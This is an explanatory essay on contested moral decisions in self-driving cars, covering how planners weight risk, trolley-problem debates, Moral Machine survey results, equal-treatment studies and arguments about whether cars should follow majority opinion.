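# Contested moral decisions in self-driving cars: following the majority or avoiding the choice

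## What moral choices does a self-driving car make?

A self-driving car is a road vehicle whose software steers, accelerates and brakes without a human driver. The software cannot always protect everybody equally well. Moving away from a cyclist can bring the car closer to a lorry, and braking hard for a pedestrian can cause a collision from behind. People disagree about how a car should share out such risks. A *contested decision* is one where a large part of the public stands on each side. The term does not imply that either side is right. For more than a decade, philosophers, engineers and lawmakers have argued over whether carmakers should follow the majority on contested decisions, design cars so that these decisions never arise, or settle them by some other procedure.

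The argument now concerns cars in daily use. *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (Axios, 2026) reports that Waymo, an American company that grew out of Google's self-driving car project, had covered 200 million driverless miles by August 2026. *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage* (Slotkin, 2026) put the figure above 220 million a month earlier, so the Axios number is probably rounded. Slotkin also reports Waymo's own safety figures, according to which its cars have 94% fewer crashes causing serious injury or worse than human drivers on the same roads, and injure 93% fewer pedestrians. He adds that peer-reviewed analyses have reached similar conclusions. These gains are a strong argument for the technology, but they don't settle who should bear the remaining risk.

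### How the software picks a path

When engineers say that a car "chooses", they mean that it carries out a calculation. In the classic design, the software identifies the objects around the car and predicts where each may move over the next few seconds. It then generates candidate trajectories for the car, each consisting of a path and a speed at every point along it. The software assigns each one a number, called its cost, and the car follows the one with the lowest cost. This cycle repeats many times a second.

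*An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) sets out a research planner of this kind, whose cost combines risk, mobility and comfort. In simplified form:

cost = (w₁ × risk) + (w₂ × lost mobility) + (w₃ × discomfort)

The higher w₁ is relative to w₂, the more speed the car gives up to remove a given risk. Measurements of the road or the tyres can't determine the correct weights, so somebody has to choose them long before the car meets a situation in which they matter.

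Because several people share the risk, the same planner weights and adds up four risk terms. A Bayes term counts the total risk to everyone, an equality term penalises differences in risk between people, a "maximin" term penalises the worst that anyone faces, and a responsibility term gives less weight to road users who caused the danger. These terms can favour different manoeuvres, since the one with the lowest total risk may put most of it on one pedestrian. When no acceptable trajectory remains, for instance because every path leads to a collision, the planner switches to a different cost function, which was also written in advance.

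*Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026) defines three alternative risk costs for a planner to minimise, which differ in whose risk they count. The egoistic cost contains only the risk that others pose to the car, the altruistic cost contains only the risk that the car poses to others, and the collective cost averages the two.

Commercial systems increasingly learn to drive from data, so engineers don't need to assign an explicit weight to each kind of injury. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a Driver, a Simulator in which the Driver trains, and a Critic that evaluates its driving. Moral priorities presumably still enter such a system through the training examples and the Critic's standard of good driving, where outsiders will find them harder to inspect. In the last second before an impact, the car can only apply what its makers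 have already built or trained into it. Waymo (2026) uses vision-language models, AI systems that interpret images and text together, to reason about unusual scenes, but reports that they are too slow for real-time control. A faster system handles the immediate steering and braking.

### The trolley, the tunnel and the engineers' objection

Public debate about these choices has mostly started from a far more dramatic case. In 1967 the British philosopher Philippa Foot imagined the driver of a runaway tram, who can stay on course and kill five workmen or steer onto another track and kill one. She compared him with a surgeon who could kill one patient and use the organs to save five. Most people accept the steering and reject the surgery, although the numbers are the same. The puzzle of explaining why is called the "trolley problem". Foot argued that the duty not to kill is stronger than the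 duty to help. The tram driver kills someone whichever track he takes, whereas the surgeon would kill one person to help five others.

The philosopher Jason Millar applied the dilemma to self-driving cars in 2014. In his tunnel problem, a car is approaching a narrow tunnel on a single-lane mountain road when a child trips and falls in front of the entrance. The car can either hit the child or swerve into the wall and kill its passenger. Millar asked what the car should do and who should decide, since an engineer who programs the answer makes a life-and-death decision on the passenger's behalf. A situation like this, in which every manoeuvre will probably hurt someone, is called an *unavoidable-harm case*. Members of the public later judged many such cases in the Moral Machine, a large online experiment.

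Many engineers think it is a mistake to ask whom a self-driving car should hit, because a car that obeys the traffic laws, keeps its distance and drives at a speed suited to what it can see should be able to brake in time. David Twohig, formerly of Waymo, calls the dilemma a myth in *Les voitures autonomes ne choisiront jamais qui doit vivre et mourir* (August 2026), a report from the French motoring site Caradisiac. He argues that, in theory, a self-driving car could not get into a position where it cannot prevent the accident. Google's head of self-driving cars was already playing down the trolley problem by December 2015, according to a Washington Post report cited in *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management* (2020). *Solving the Single-Vehicle Self-Driving Car Trolley Problem* (Davnall, 2019) reaches the related conclusion that braking in a straight line is always less risky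 than swerving, given how little the car can know about the outcome and how braking and tyre grip work.

*Self-protective and self-sacrificing preferences of pedestrians and passengers in moral dilemmas* concludes that self-driving cars cannot avoid every accident, however reliable they become, because they share the road with pedestrians, human drivers and animals, whose behaviour is hard to predict. In January 2026 a Waymo car struck a child near a primary school in Santa Monica, California. According to the company's account in MotorBox's *Waymo vuole dimostrare che i suoi robotaxi sono più sicuri degli umani*, the car had slowed from 27 km/h to about 10 km/h, while an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 22 km/h. That comparison comes from Waymo's own model, which had acknowledged limits.

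So a car can run out of room to avoid harm. But the account mentions no second person whom the car might have hit instead, and in that respect the crash fits the engineers' view better than Millar's. The moral decision, how fast a car should drive past a primary school, came earlier and looks nothing like a trolley case.

### Risk in ordinary driving

Speed near a school is one part of *risk distribution*, the way a driving policy divides the chance of injury among occupants, pedestrians, cyclists and others. Krügel and Uhl (2024), in *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, argue that every manoeuvre in everyday traffic redistributes risk, and that a rule such as "hit the brakes" does not remove the question of how to distribute it. They point to patents in which Google, and later Waymo, described scoring each possible action by multiplying the size of every bad outcome by its probability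 and adding the results. The patents do not specify who decides how bad each outcome is. Another Google patent, on lane position, describes moving away from a truck for the car's own safety, even if this brings it nearer to a small car on the other side. It also describes leaving more room for vulnerable road users. Patents show what a company has considered, but its cars may behave differently.

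A car's lane position affects who is at risk of injury, as an example with invented numbers shows. A car passes between a lorry on its left and a cyclist on its right a million times. Half of its collisions with the cyclist seriously injure the cyclist, and a quarter of its collisions with the lorry seriously injure someone in the car. The software can keep the car in the middle of the gap or move it 30 cm towards the lorry.

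| Per million passes (stipulated) | Middle of the gap | 30 cm nearer the lorry |
|---|---|---|
| Contacts with the cyclist | 4 | 2 |
| Contacts with the lorry | 4 | 8 |
| Cyclists seriously injured | 2 | 1 |
| Occupants seriously injured | 1 | 2 |
| All serious injuries | 3 | 3 |

Moving the car 30 cm transfers one serious injury from the cyclist to the people in the car without changing the total number of serious injuries. A planner that minimises collisions stays in the middle, where there are 8 rather than 10. A planner that minimises serious injuries rates both positions equally. Let C be the weight on an injury to a cyclist and O the weight on an injury to an occupant. The weighted total is 2C + O in the middle and C + 2O in the shifted position, so a planner that minimises it moves the car exactly when C is greater than O. An egoistic risk cost (O > C) keeps the car in the middle,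 an altruistic one (C > O) moves it, and a collective one (C = O) rates both positions equally.

Other numbers would break the tie, but the trade-off would remain. Between the lorry and the cyclist, every centimetre in either direction shifts risk from one party to the other, so any position implies some rate of exchange between them. An engineer who centres the car because the centre looks neutral has, on these numbers, accepted two injured cyclists for every injured occupant. The car could also hang back until the gap widens, which lowers both risks but delays the passengers and the traffic behind them. This is often sensible, though how long to wait also depends on how the risks and the delay are weighted. One human driver has no reason to calculate any of this, but software applies the same choice to every car that runs it. In a fleet that made ten million such passes a year, a 30 cm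 setting would lead to ten more injured occupants and ten fewer injured cyclists.

Krügel and Uhl gave a similar choice to a representative sample of 1,807 people in Germany. Each participant saw one traffic situation and could place a self-driving car at any of 99 positions between two other road users. The middle position had the lowest chance of a collision, and any collision would kill everyone involved. On average, people moved the car away from the vehicle with more passengers, by roughly two of the 99 steps for each additional passenger. They did much the same when they had to imagine themselves inside the car, which meant accepting a little more risk to protect others. In a follow-up, 92% of participants correctly identified the middle as the place where a collision was least likely, so confusion does not explain the result. However, the shifts are small, and participants gave up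 nothing by being generous in a survey. Krügel and Uhl suggest repeating the study with money at stake.

Trade-offs between occupants and people outside the car have also occurred on real streets. *Dilemme conceptuel*, an article on the French site Developpez, describes how a man in San Francisco spent about six minutes hitting the windows of a stationary Waymo car and threatening to kill its three passengers. The car would not drive off while he stood close to it. The software was working as intended, but a rule that normally protects people outside the car kept the passengers in danger.

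### The dispute over trolley cases

If ordinary driving involves so many of the moral choices, trolley cases may be a waste of effort. In *Ethical Challenges Self-Driving Cars Will Face Every Day*, the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich calls extreme situations a distraction and argues that mundane ones, such as crosswalks, raise the hard questions, which a city or a society has to agree on. In *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, Keeling (2019) replies to a more technical paper Himmelreich published in 2018 and to similar arguments by other philosophers.

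Himmelreich doubts that a self-driving car could both face a trolley-style dilemma and be able to choose the outcome. A car travelling slowly enough to make a meaningful choice is unlikely to face such a dilemma, and one travelling fast enough to face it probably lacks the control to choose. Keeling mentions a possible counterexample, in which a bus swerves into the car's lane on a two-lane bridge, but then grants the point and denies that it matters. He compares trolley cases to the ideal gas law, which describes real gases well in many conditions even though no real gas meets its assumptions. Trolley cases, he argues, similarly isolate morally relevant features. Suppose a motorcyclist is skidding towards a crowd. The car can brake, and the crowd will die, or it can ram the motorcyclist, which kills him and saves the crowd. If only the amount of harm mattered, the car would have to ram him.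 Keeling thinks it is permissible for the car to brake, and infers that the difference between doing harm and allowing it also matters. Readers who do not share his intuition will not accept the inference, but the example does not depend on such a skid ever happening.

The philosophers Sven Nyholm and Jilles Smids raise a second objection, that reasoning about risks differs in kind from reasoning about known outcomes. Keeling answers with expected utility, the standard model of decision under risk, which multiplies the value of each possible outcome of an action by its probability, adds up the products, and selects the action with the highest sum. Trolley cases are relevant only to the values. In the lorry example, better sensors and more data would improve the estimates of how often the car touches the cyclist, but would not help determine C and O. Keeling's answer is good but incomplete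 because, as Krügel and Uhl point out, expected utility is only one way to evaluate risk, even for a utilitarian. People who agree on the values can still differ in their attitudes to risk. For example, someone who prefers one certain death to two need not also prefer a one-in-two chance of one death to a one-in-three chance of two.

Himmelreich objects that trolley cases suit a car that follows explicit rules, whereas engineers now rely heavily on neural networks, which contain no such rules. Keeling accepts that this defeats any attempt to install answers to trolley cases as instructions for crashes. He defends a more modest use of the cases, which is to help designers work out what matters before they build anything.

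Himmelreich and Keeling disagree most sharply about politics. Himmelreich argues that people will keep disagreeing about moral principles, so a society needs a compromise between values rather than one person's solution to a dilemma. Keeling agrees that broad acceptance is necessary but denies that it is enough, because a society could broadly accept an immoral rule.

Keeling has the stronger argument about relevance, since a case need not be realistic to show that something matters. But a planner also needs a weight for each thing that matters, and trolley cases offer little help in setting those weights. We can't work out the ratio of C to O just from knowing that the cyclist and the occupant both matter.

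The political disagreement extends well beyond trolley cases because it involves three questions that are easily confused: what people think about the 30 cm, whether the car ought to move, and who may set the distance. Surveys can answer the first. The second is a moral question, and a majority can get it wrong. The third is about authority, and a company could choose the right distance but have no right to choose it alone. Companies now decide much of this themselves, within legal limits. Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025) sets out the company's own twelve criteria for judging that its cars pose no unreasonable risk, and acknowledges that the industry has no consensus on how to make that case. When the Open Roboethics Initiative, a research group, polled readers about the tunnel problem, 44% wanted the passenger to decide, 33% wanted lawmakers to, and only 12% chose the designer or manufacturer.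 The respondents volunteered for an online poll and do not represent the public.

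## On which of these choices is the public divided?

People in one country may disagree about self-driving cars, countries may differ from one another, and one person may hold conflicting views. Much of the evidence on disagreement within and between countries comes from the Moral Machine, a website that asked any visitor to judge cases where harm was unavoidable.

### The Moral Machine experiment

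Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and several other universities opened the Moral Machine website in June 2016. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reports 39.61 million decisions by about 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories. Every scenario showed a self-driving car whose brakes had failed. The car would kill one group if it stayed on course and another if it swerved, and visitors clicked on the outcome they preferred. In one scenario, staying on course kills two elderly men and an elderly woman crossing against the signal, while swerving kills the man, woman and boy in the car.

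Each session had 13 scenarios. One was entirely random. The other twelve included two scenarios for each of six features of the victims: species (human or pet), number, age, sex, physical fitness and social status. In each of these twelve, the software also randomly varied which group would die if the car did nothing, whether one group was inside the car, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally. This produced about 26 million possible scenarios.

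The random variation lets researchers separate the effects of the nine attributes. A boy inside the car and an old man crossing on red differ in three ways, so researchers can't tell from one visitor's choice which difference mattered. Over millions of choices, young characters appear inside and outside the car, and on red and green signals, in known proportions. The other attributes then average out, and researchers can estimate how much age matters. Statisticians call this method conjoint analysis.

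For each attribute, the method gives an effect size, which is the difference between two probabilities. The effect size for age was 0.49. Averaged over the other attributes, the probability that visitors spared the younger group was 0.49 higher than the probability that they spared the older one. This does not mean that 49% of people voted for the young. To get an approximate share of decisions, let p be the probability of sparing the younger group. Since one group is always spared, the probability of sparing the older group is 1 − p, and so:

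effect size = p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

p = (1 + effect size) / 2

A difference of 0.50 therefore corresponds to a split of about 75 to 25, and a difference of 0.06 to about 53 to 47. The table lists the nine attributes from strongest to weakest.

| Visitors tended to spare | Effect size | Approximate split of decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Humans over pets | 0.58 | 79 to 21 |
| More lives over fewer | 0.51 | 75 to 25 |
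| The young over the old | 0.49 | 75 to 25 |
| In descending order: people crossing legally, people of higher status, the fit, women, pedestrians | between 0.49 and 0.06 | between 75 to 25 and 53 to 47 |
| Whoever would survive if the car stayed on course | 0.06 | 53 to 47 |

The conversion works only because of how the software paired the groups. Scenarios about sex always set men against women, and scenarios about age always set a younger group against an older one. Awad and colleagues note in their supplement that adding scenarios with similar groups on both sides, and giving them equal weight, would roughly halve the effects of species, age, sex, fitness and status. A choice between two groups of women can't show a preference between men and women, so including it pulls the estimated effect of sex towards zero. The effect sizes therefore depend partly on the study's design, and a car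 designer could not use them directly as weights.

Taken at face value, the table shows that people are almost evenly divided on whether the car should stay on course, but broadly agree on saving humans, saving more lives and saving the young. Awad and colleagues describe a moderate preference for saving people who are crossing legally and a weak preference for saving pedestrians over passengers.

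The site's visitors were 15 percentage points more likely to spare a girl than an adult, and the four characters they spared most were a baby in a pushchair, a girl, a boy and a pregnant woman. They spared a homeless person less often than an executive, and a criminal less often than a dog. Presumably few people would want a carmaker to program cars to follow that ranking, so it is unclear what the visitors meant by their choices.

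### What a split in decisions can hide

An even split can come from two opposed groups or from a public that hardly cares, and the effect size can't distinguish them. Suppose, as a simplification, that everyone either always spares the young, always spares the old, or ignores age and decides on other grounds. People who ignore age spare the young half the time, so they add nothing to the effect size. The effect size is then the share who always spare the young minus the share who always spare the old, which is zero whenever the two shares are equal, whether they are large or small.

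An effect of 0.06 for staying on course could come from a hypothetical public in which 53% always want the car to stay and 47% always want it to swerve. It could also come from one in which 6% always want it to stay and 94% decide on other grounds. The decision is contested only in the first case. Strong effects are ambiguous in the same way. An effect of 0.49 for age could come from a public in which about half always spare the young and the other half ignore age, so many people may not want age to count, despite the apparent agreement on children.

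The public does not divide along the usual social lines. Awad and colleagues compared the answers of 492,921 visitors who also gave their age, sex, education, income, politics and religion, and found that none of these characteristics produced groups with opposite preferences. Men and women both tended to spare women, for example, although women did so more strongly. *Exploring Persona-dependent LLM Alignment for the Moral Machine Experiment* (Kim, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) used the same answers as a benchmark for chatbots. In the human data, differences were larger by age and sex than by other characteristics, while conservatives and progressives answered much alike, which is unusual for a public controversy. A carmaker therefore couldn't predict someone's answer from how they vote, but people within each group may still disagree, since a group's average can lean one way while many of its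 members lean the other.

### When people may choose equal treatment

The Moral Machine did not let people answer that a car should ignore a feature such as sex. In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Bigman and Gray (2020) tested whether that omission shaped the results. They recruited 1,174 people in the United States and 1,178 in the United Kingdom, in samples that roughly matched the national populations, and randomly assigned each person to one of two versions of a questionnaire. The first version asked about one feature at a time and offered two options, such as killing men to save women or killing women to save men. The second version added a third option, which was to treat the lives of both groups equally.

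Among people who could choose only between saving men and saving women, 87.7% chose women. When others were also given the option of treating the sexes equally, 97.9% chose it. The forced choice therefore created apparent agreement on saving women, even though nearly everyone preferred a car that ignores sex.

Bigman and Gray say that their two-option results closely match the Moral Machine's, but the results agree only in direction, not in size. Sex was one of the weaker influences in the Moral Machine, and its effect converts to a majority well short of the 87.7% in Bigman and Gray's study. The difference is probably because their questionnaire isolated each feature, so people with even a slight preference for saving women had nothing else to base their choice on. Visitors to the Moral Machine could also consider who was crossing legally or whether the car would have to swerve.

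In a reply published with the comment, Awad and colleagues objected that the first two options mentioned killing, whereas the third mentioned only treating lives equally. They said the third could just as accurately have read "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people", which sounds much worse. Bigman and Gray had anticipated part of this objection. In their second study, with 843 Americans, the third option was for the car to decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering the feature being tested. Large majorities still chose it for sex (92.6%), fitness (88.8%) and social status (84.7%).

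The reply noted that on half of the questions, support for equal treatment fell by 16 to 27 percentage points from the first study to the second. Wording probably explains some of this. But the second study used an online panel of Americans, while the first used two roughly representative national samples, so the whole drop can't be attributed to wording. And a preference that 92.6% of respondents still express after such a change is hardly an artefact of wording.

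A third study asked 993 Americans which of two cars should be allowed on the road. One considered only structural features, such as the number of people and whether the car would have to swerve. The other also considered personal features such as age, sex and status. The first car was chosen by 89.9%. This result doesn't show what people thought of each personal feature, because the second car combined them. Someone who wanted the car to spare children but objected to its favouring the rich would have had good reason to reject it.

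Awad and colleagues also had unpublished data from nine sliders, one for each attribute, which visitors to the Moral Machine could set after playing to show how much each attribute should matter. The midpoint meant equal treatment. Among the 585,531 people who moved at least one slider, the midpoint was the most common position for sex, fitness, passengers against pedestrians, and staying against swerving. It was also the most common for social status, although the same visitors had favoured people of higher status when judging the scenarios. On the other four sliders, answers clearly favoured humans, larger numbers, the young and people crossing legally.

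Each slider started at an estimate of the visitor's own preference, calculated from the choices they had just made, rather than at the midpoint. People often leave a setting near where they find it. This makes the result for status more convincing, because visitors had to move away from their earlier choices, and the result for age less convincing, because visitors who accepted the starting position merely repeated theirs. Awad and colleagues found the same pattern when they counted only visitors who had moved the slider in question. This is some reassurance, although a person can move a slider and still stay close to its starting point.

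The next table compares the three methods. Pets are missing because Bigman and Gray did not ask about them.

| Feature | Choices in the Moral Machine | Moral Machine sliders | With an equal-treatment option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of lives | Strongly for more | For more | The one question in the first study where equal treatment was not the commonest answer |
| Age | Strongly for the young | For the young | About 80% for equal treatment |
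| Legal crossing | Moderately for the lawful | For the lawful | Equal treatment commonest in the first study; 53.1% for the lawful in the second |
| Social status | For higher status | Midpoint | 84.7% for ignoring it in the second study |
| Fitness | For the fit | Midpoint | 88.8% for ignoring it in the second study |
| Sex | For women | Midpoint | 97.9% for equal treatment, then 92.6% for ignoring it |
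| Passengers or pedestrians | Weakly for pedestrians | Midpoint | Equal treatment commonest in the first study |
| Staying or swerving | 53 to 47 for staying | Midpoint | Equal treatment commonest in the first study |

Sex, fitness and status are therefore poor examples of contested decisions. The Moral Machine results suggest that visitors sometimes used these features to choose whom to save, but most people say a car should ignore them when given that option. Most people want the car to save more lives, whichever method is used to measure their views.

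The public is much more clearly divided over how the car should treat people crossing illegally. In the second study, only 53.1% wanted the car to favour people who obey the law. The most common answer also changed between the two studies, so a small change in wording or sample might reverse the result.

Age is harder to classify. About 80% of people chose equal treatment for children and the elderly when Bigman and Gray offered it as a general policy, yet the Moral Machine's visitors consistently spared the young, both in the scenarios and on the sliders. Awad and colleagues suggest that the methods may measure different parts of one stable set of preferences, or that people may not have settled preferences. They also argue that anyone who wanted the car to ignore age could have ignored it when playing, and that the effect of age would have vanished if millions had done so. This shows that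 many visitors used age, but not that they wanted it written into a rule, since someone who has to choose between a child and a pensioner may save the child and still dislike the idea of a car that sorts people by age.

### Differences between countries

Awad and colleagues calculated the nine effects for each of the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents and grouped countries with similar results, which produced three clusters. The Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe. The Eastern cluster contains countries such as Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. The Southern cluster contains Latin America, France and some territories with historical links to France. The same clusters appeared among participants who looked only at the pictures and did not open the written descriptions, so language differences probably do not explain them.

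Participants in the Eastern cluster had a much weaker preference for sparing the young than those elsewhere, and a weaker preference for sparing people of high status. Participants in the Southern cluster had stronger than average preferences for sparing both groups. They also favoured women and fit people more strongly, but had a weaker preference for sparing humans over pets. The three clusters differed little in how strongly they favoured people crossing legally, or pedestrians over passengers.

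Some of these differences correlate with features of the countries. Participants from more individualistic cultures put more weight on saving the greater number. Participants from richer countries with stronger legal institutions were less inclined to spare people who crossed illegally, and those from countries with more economic inequality favoured high-status characters more. Awad and colleagues also found that participants from countries culturally closer to the United States tended to answer more like Americans (a correlation of 0.49). These are correlations between national averages, so they do not show that inequality, for instance, causes anyone to favour an executive over a homeless person.

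The clusters differ mainly in how strongly people hold a preference, and much less in its direction. In nearly all countries participants favoured women, and when Kim and colleagues averaged the results for Western and Eastern countries separately, all nine preferences pointed the same way in both. But people in two countries can both prefer to save more lives and to save the young, and still disagree about whom a car should hit, because they hold those preferences with different strengths. Suppose, with invented weights, that a car must hit either one child or two elderly people, and that both countries give each life a weight of 1 and add something extra for a child. If the first country adds 0.5, the child counts for 1.5 against 2 for the elderly people, so the car should hit the child. If the second adds 1.5, the child counts for 2.5, so the car should hit the elderly people.

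The Moral Machine site also offered a "Classic" mode with three older trolley cases, in which a person, not a car, must decide whether to sacrifice one life to save several. In 2020 the researchers published answers from more than 40 countries, each with at least 200 participants. Acceptance of the sacrifice again varied with culture, so national differences are not limited to opinions about machines. In all these comparisons, however, each country is represented only by people who chose to visit a website, which matters when deciding whose values to count.

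### One person, two answers

A year before the Moral Machine opened, three of its researchers began studying a conflict that comparing groups would not reveal. *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2016) reports six online surveys of Americans, conducted between June and November 2015. In the first, 76% of the 182 participants thought it more moral for a self-driving car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. The participants' median answer on how cars should be programmed was 85, on a scale from 0 (protect the passenger at all costs) to 100 (minimise casualties).

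People broadly agree in principle that a self-driving car should save the greater number, but they are closely divided on how many people it must save before it may kill its passenger. In the second survey, average approval of sacrificing the passenger was 23% when this would save only one pedestrian. Approval rose with the number of lives at stake, and the preference for sacrifice was already strong at five, so approval must pass 50% somewhere between one pedestrian and five.

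Bonnefon and colleagues found this conflict when they asked people what they would buy. In the third survey, participants imagined riding with another person, in some cases a family member. On average, they still rated sacrificing the passengers as moral. But their median likelihood of buying a car that minimised casualties was 19 out of 100 when it would sacrifice them and a relative, compared with 50 for a car that protected its passengers.

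In the fourth survey, participants accepted cars that would kill one person to save ten, but were less willing to buy one if they would be the person killed. They divided 100 points among several programs three times, first by how moral each program was, then by how comfortable they were with other people's cars using it, and finally by how likely they were to buy a car that used it. A program that killed its own passenger to save ten people received a median of 50 points for morality and 50 for use in other people's cars, but only 33 for purchase. A program that saved ten people by killing a pedestrian received significantly more points for purchase.

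Economists call this a social dilemma. A pedestrian is safer if everyone else's car minimises casualties, and a passenger is safer in a car that puts its passengers first. A buyer gets both advantages by choosing a protective car while others choose cars that minimise casualties. If all buyers choose protective cars, the outcome is one that most of them consider worse.

Participants also disliked the idea of a law requiring every car to minimise casualties. Average support for legally enforcing the sacrifice stayed below the midpoint of the scale in every scenario. In the sixth survey, the median likelihood of buying a self-driving car was 59 out of 100 without such a law and 21 with it. Bonnefon and colleagues conclude that the law could increase deaths overall if it kept people in more dangerous human-driven cars for longer.

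That conclusion depends on what people said in 2015 about a product they could not buy. The surveys were small, participants were recruited from an online labour market for 25 cents each, and the paper warns that early attitudes may not last. Robotaxis have also changed the decision, because someone who hails one chooses between that ride and another way of travelling, and seldom thinks about how the car is programmed. But the gap between what people approve of and what they would buy appeared in more than one survey and under different kinds of question, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

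Polling could therefore correctly show both majority support for self-sacrificing cars, if the questions covered only morality, and little demand for them, if the questions covered only purchases. A carmaker that wanted to follow public opinion would first have to decide whether to follow people's moral views or their buying preferences.

### Risks instead of certain deaths

All of these surveys describe crashes in which it is certain who will die. Awad and colleagues acknowledge that this is unrealistic, since their scenarios left no doubt about who the characters were or what would happen to them. A real car would have to estimate both. *Crowdsourcing Moral Machines* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2020) describes a "statistical trolley problem", in which small shifts of risk add up to different deaths over millions of miles. In its hypothetical example, conventional cars kill 100 people,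 and either of two programs would reduce this to 20.

| Deaths (invented numbers) | Passengers | Cyclists | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional cars | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Program A | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Program B | 1 | 19 | 20 |

The Moral Machine results help very little here. Visitors strongly preferred saving more lives, but that preference can't decide between the programs because each saves the same number. Visitors showed only a weak preference between saving people inside the car and people outside it, and the most common slider position was the midpoint. The scenarios did not include cyclists.

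Giving passengers and cyclists the same weight doesn't settle the matter either, because both programs prevent the same number of deaths. Many people would probably object to Program B, which prevents 79 of the 80 passenger deaths but only one of the 20 cyclist deaths. Program A prevents about four-fifths of the passenger deaths and three-quarters of the cyclist deaths, so both groups share in the improvement. A scenario with a single crash can't test this concern, because it has no earlier level of risk from which to measure each group's gain. Awad and colleagues accept that answers to all-or-nothing cases don't solve the statistical problem and present them as a starting point for studying it.

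The German study by Krügel and Uhl asked where a car should drive between two other road users, a situation closer to ordinary driving. Participants could leave the car in the middle, so they did not have to favor either road user. The shifts they chose from the middle were small and hardly changed when they imagined themselves in the car. The American surveys, by contrast, found a wide gap between what people thought was right and what they wanted for themselves.

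The size of the stakes may explain the difference. The Americans had to imagine buying a car that would kill them, perhaps along with a relative, while the Germans accepted a slightly higher chance of a crash. People may be willing to give up a little safety for strangers even if they would refuse to give up their lives. One study also asked about a purchase and the other about a position on the road, and in both the participants' choices had no real consequences for them. The comparison therefore only suggests that the conflict within one person is milder for everyday risks.

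An average shift of a few steps also does not show whether the public is divided. Nearly everyone might move the car a little, or most people might leave it in the middle while a minority moves it far to one side. To learn whether the 30 cm between the lorry and the cyclist is a contested decision, researchers would have to count how many people choose each position and ask those who choose the middle how strongly they would object to a car that moved.

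## Why should a machine follow the majority?

Even if researchers ran such a study and found that most people want the car to move 30 cm towards the lorry, a carmaker would need a reason to follow the majority. Advocates of using public opinion have offered four: ethicists have no agreed theory to program instead, every person's view deserves equal weight, many people together make fewer mistakes than one, and the public will reject cars that offend it. These reasons rest on different assumptions, so an objection that refutes one may not refute another.

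### No agreed theory to program

Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, start from the lack of an agreed theory. They used the answers of 1.3 million Moral Machine visitors to build a prototype that picks an outcome in unavoidable-harm cases. Their argument has four steps:

1. In such a case, the car needs some way of ranking the outcomes.
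2. Philosophers have debated ethical principles for centuries without settling on a set that engineers could program.
3. Without correct principles, the best substitute is an approximation that society agrees on.
4. Combining many people's opinions about particular cases produces that approximation.

Noothigattu and colleagues intend the vote as a last resort, for when the car can no longer avoid the dilemma and the law does not settle it. Engineers could add principles as people come to agree on them, and leave only the remaining cases to the vote.

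People who disagree about moral theory can still agree about cases. A philosopher who wants to minimise total harm and one who believes in inviolable rights may both refuse to let a car choose its victims by sex, and nearly everyone in Bigman and Gray's surveys refused too. Engineers can program shared answers like this without waiting for a theory or holding a vote. A vote would matter only in cases where people disagree, and on those society has agreed on nothing. Noothigattu and colleagues ask how society can agree when even ethicists cannot, and answer that software can combine people's opinions anyway. But a voting rule can produce a winner from almost any set of opinions, including closely divided ones, so the existence of a winner does not show that people agree.

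It is also unclear what the combined opinion approximates. If each case has a correct answer, somebody has to show that people's opinions tend towards it. If no answer is correct, there is nothing to approximate, and the reason for counting opinions must be that counting is fair. The lack of an agreed theory therefore can't justify a vote without a further claim that voting is accurate or fair.

### From what people prefer to what is right

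A perfect survey would establish what people prefer, but a carmaker would need a further reason to conclude that the car ought to act on that preference. Visitors to the Moral Machine spared a homeless person less often than an executive, and measuring this preference more accurately would not make it right to build a car that did the same.

Several philosophers think the whole project rests on confusion about this. Harris (2020), in *The Immoral Machine*, accuses Awad and colleagues of "breathtakingly reckless assumptions" about the nature of morality and the law, and about what current self-driving cars can decide. The abstract of a talk by the philosopher Hubert Etienne, on the University of Oxford's *When AI Ethics Goes Astray* page, describes the approach as "deeply incompatible with a moral investigation". It also warns that computational social choice, the use of algorithms to combine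 people's preferences, is a great danger to democracies. LaCroix (2022), in *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines*, argues that using dilemmas to check whether a machine decides well misunderstands their purpose. Foot used her tram driver to explore a moral distinction, and counting how many people would steer the tram does not show which choice is right.

People's moral judgments might still be evidence of what is right, much as witnesses' statements are evidence of what happened. But witnesses' agreement is weaker evidence if they didn't see clearly or if something misled them all in the same way, and survey answers have both problems.

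Something misleads everyone in the same way when a widely shared preference is a prejudice. Noothigattu and colleagues concede that visitors may have been poorly informed or hasty, but expect much of this noise to cancel out when software combines the answers. That is true of errors peculiar to individuals. Write the weight that person i puts on a feature, such as social status, as

xᵢ = t + b + eᵢ

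where t is the weight the feature deserves, b is a bias that everyone shares, and eᵢ is the person's own error. If the individual errors are independent and average zero, the mean of all the answers approaches t + b as the number of people grows. Suppose, with invented numbers, that status deserves no weight (t = 0), the shared bias is 0.3, and individual errors have a typical size of 1. Among 1.3 million people, the individual errors would typically shift the average by about 0.001, but the bias of 0.3 would remain in full. A larger survey only measures the prejudice more precisely. Designers could remove suspect features before counting, but they would then be relying on a moral judgment that did not come from the count.

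Few survey answers are considered judgments, which people still hold once they know the facts and have heard the arguments. Rigley (2022), summarizing Etienne's paper *When AI Ethics Goes Astray*, writes that the moral compasses the researchers recorded are fickle, contradictory and error-prone. People's answers changed when Bigman and Gray offered equal treatment as an option, which lends this some support.

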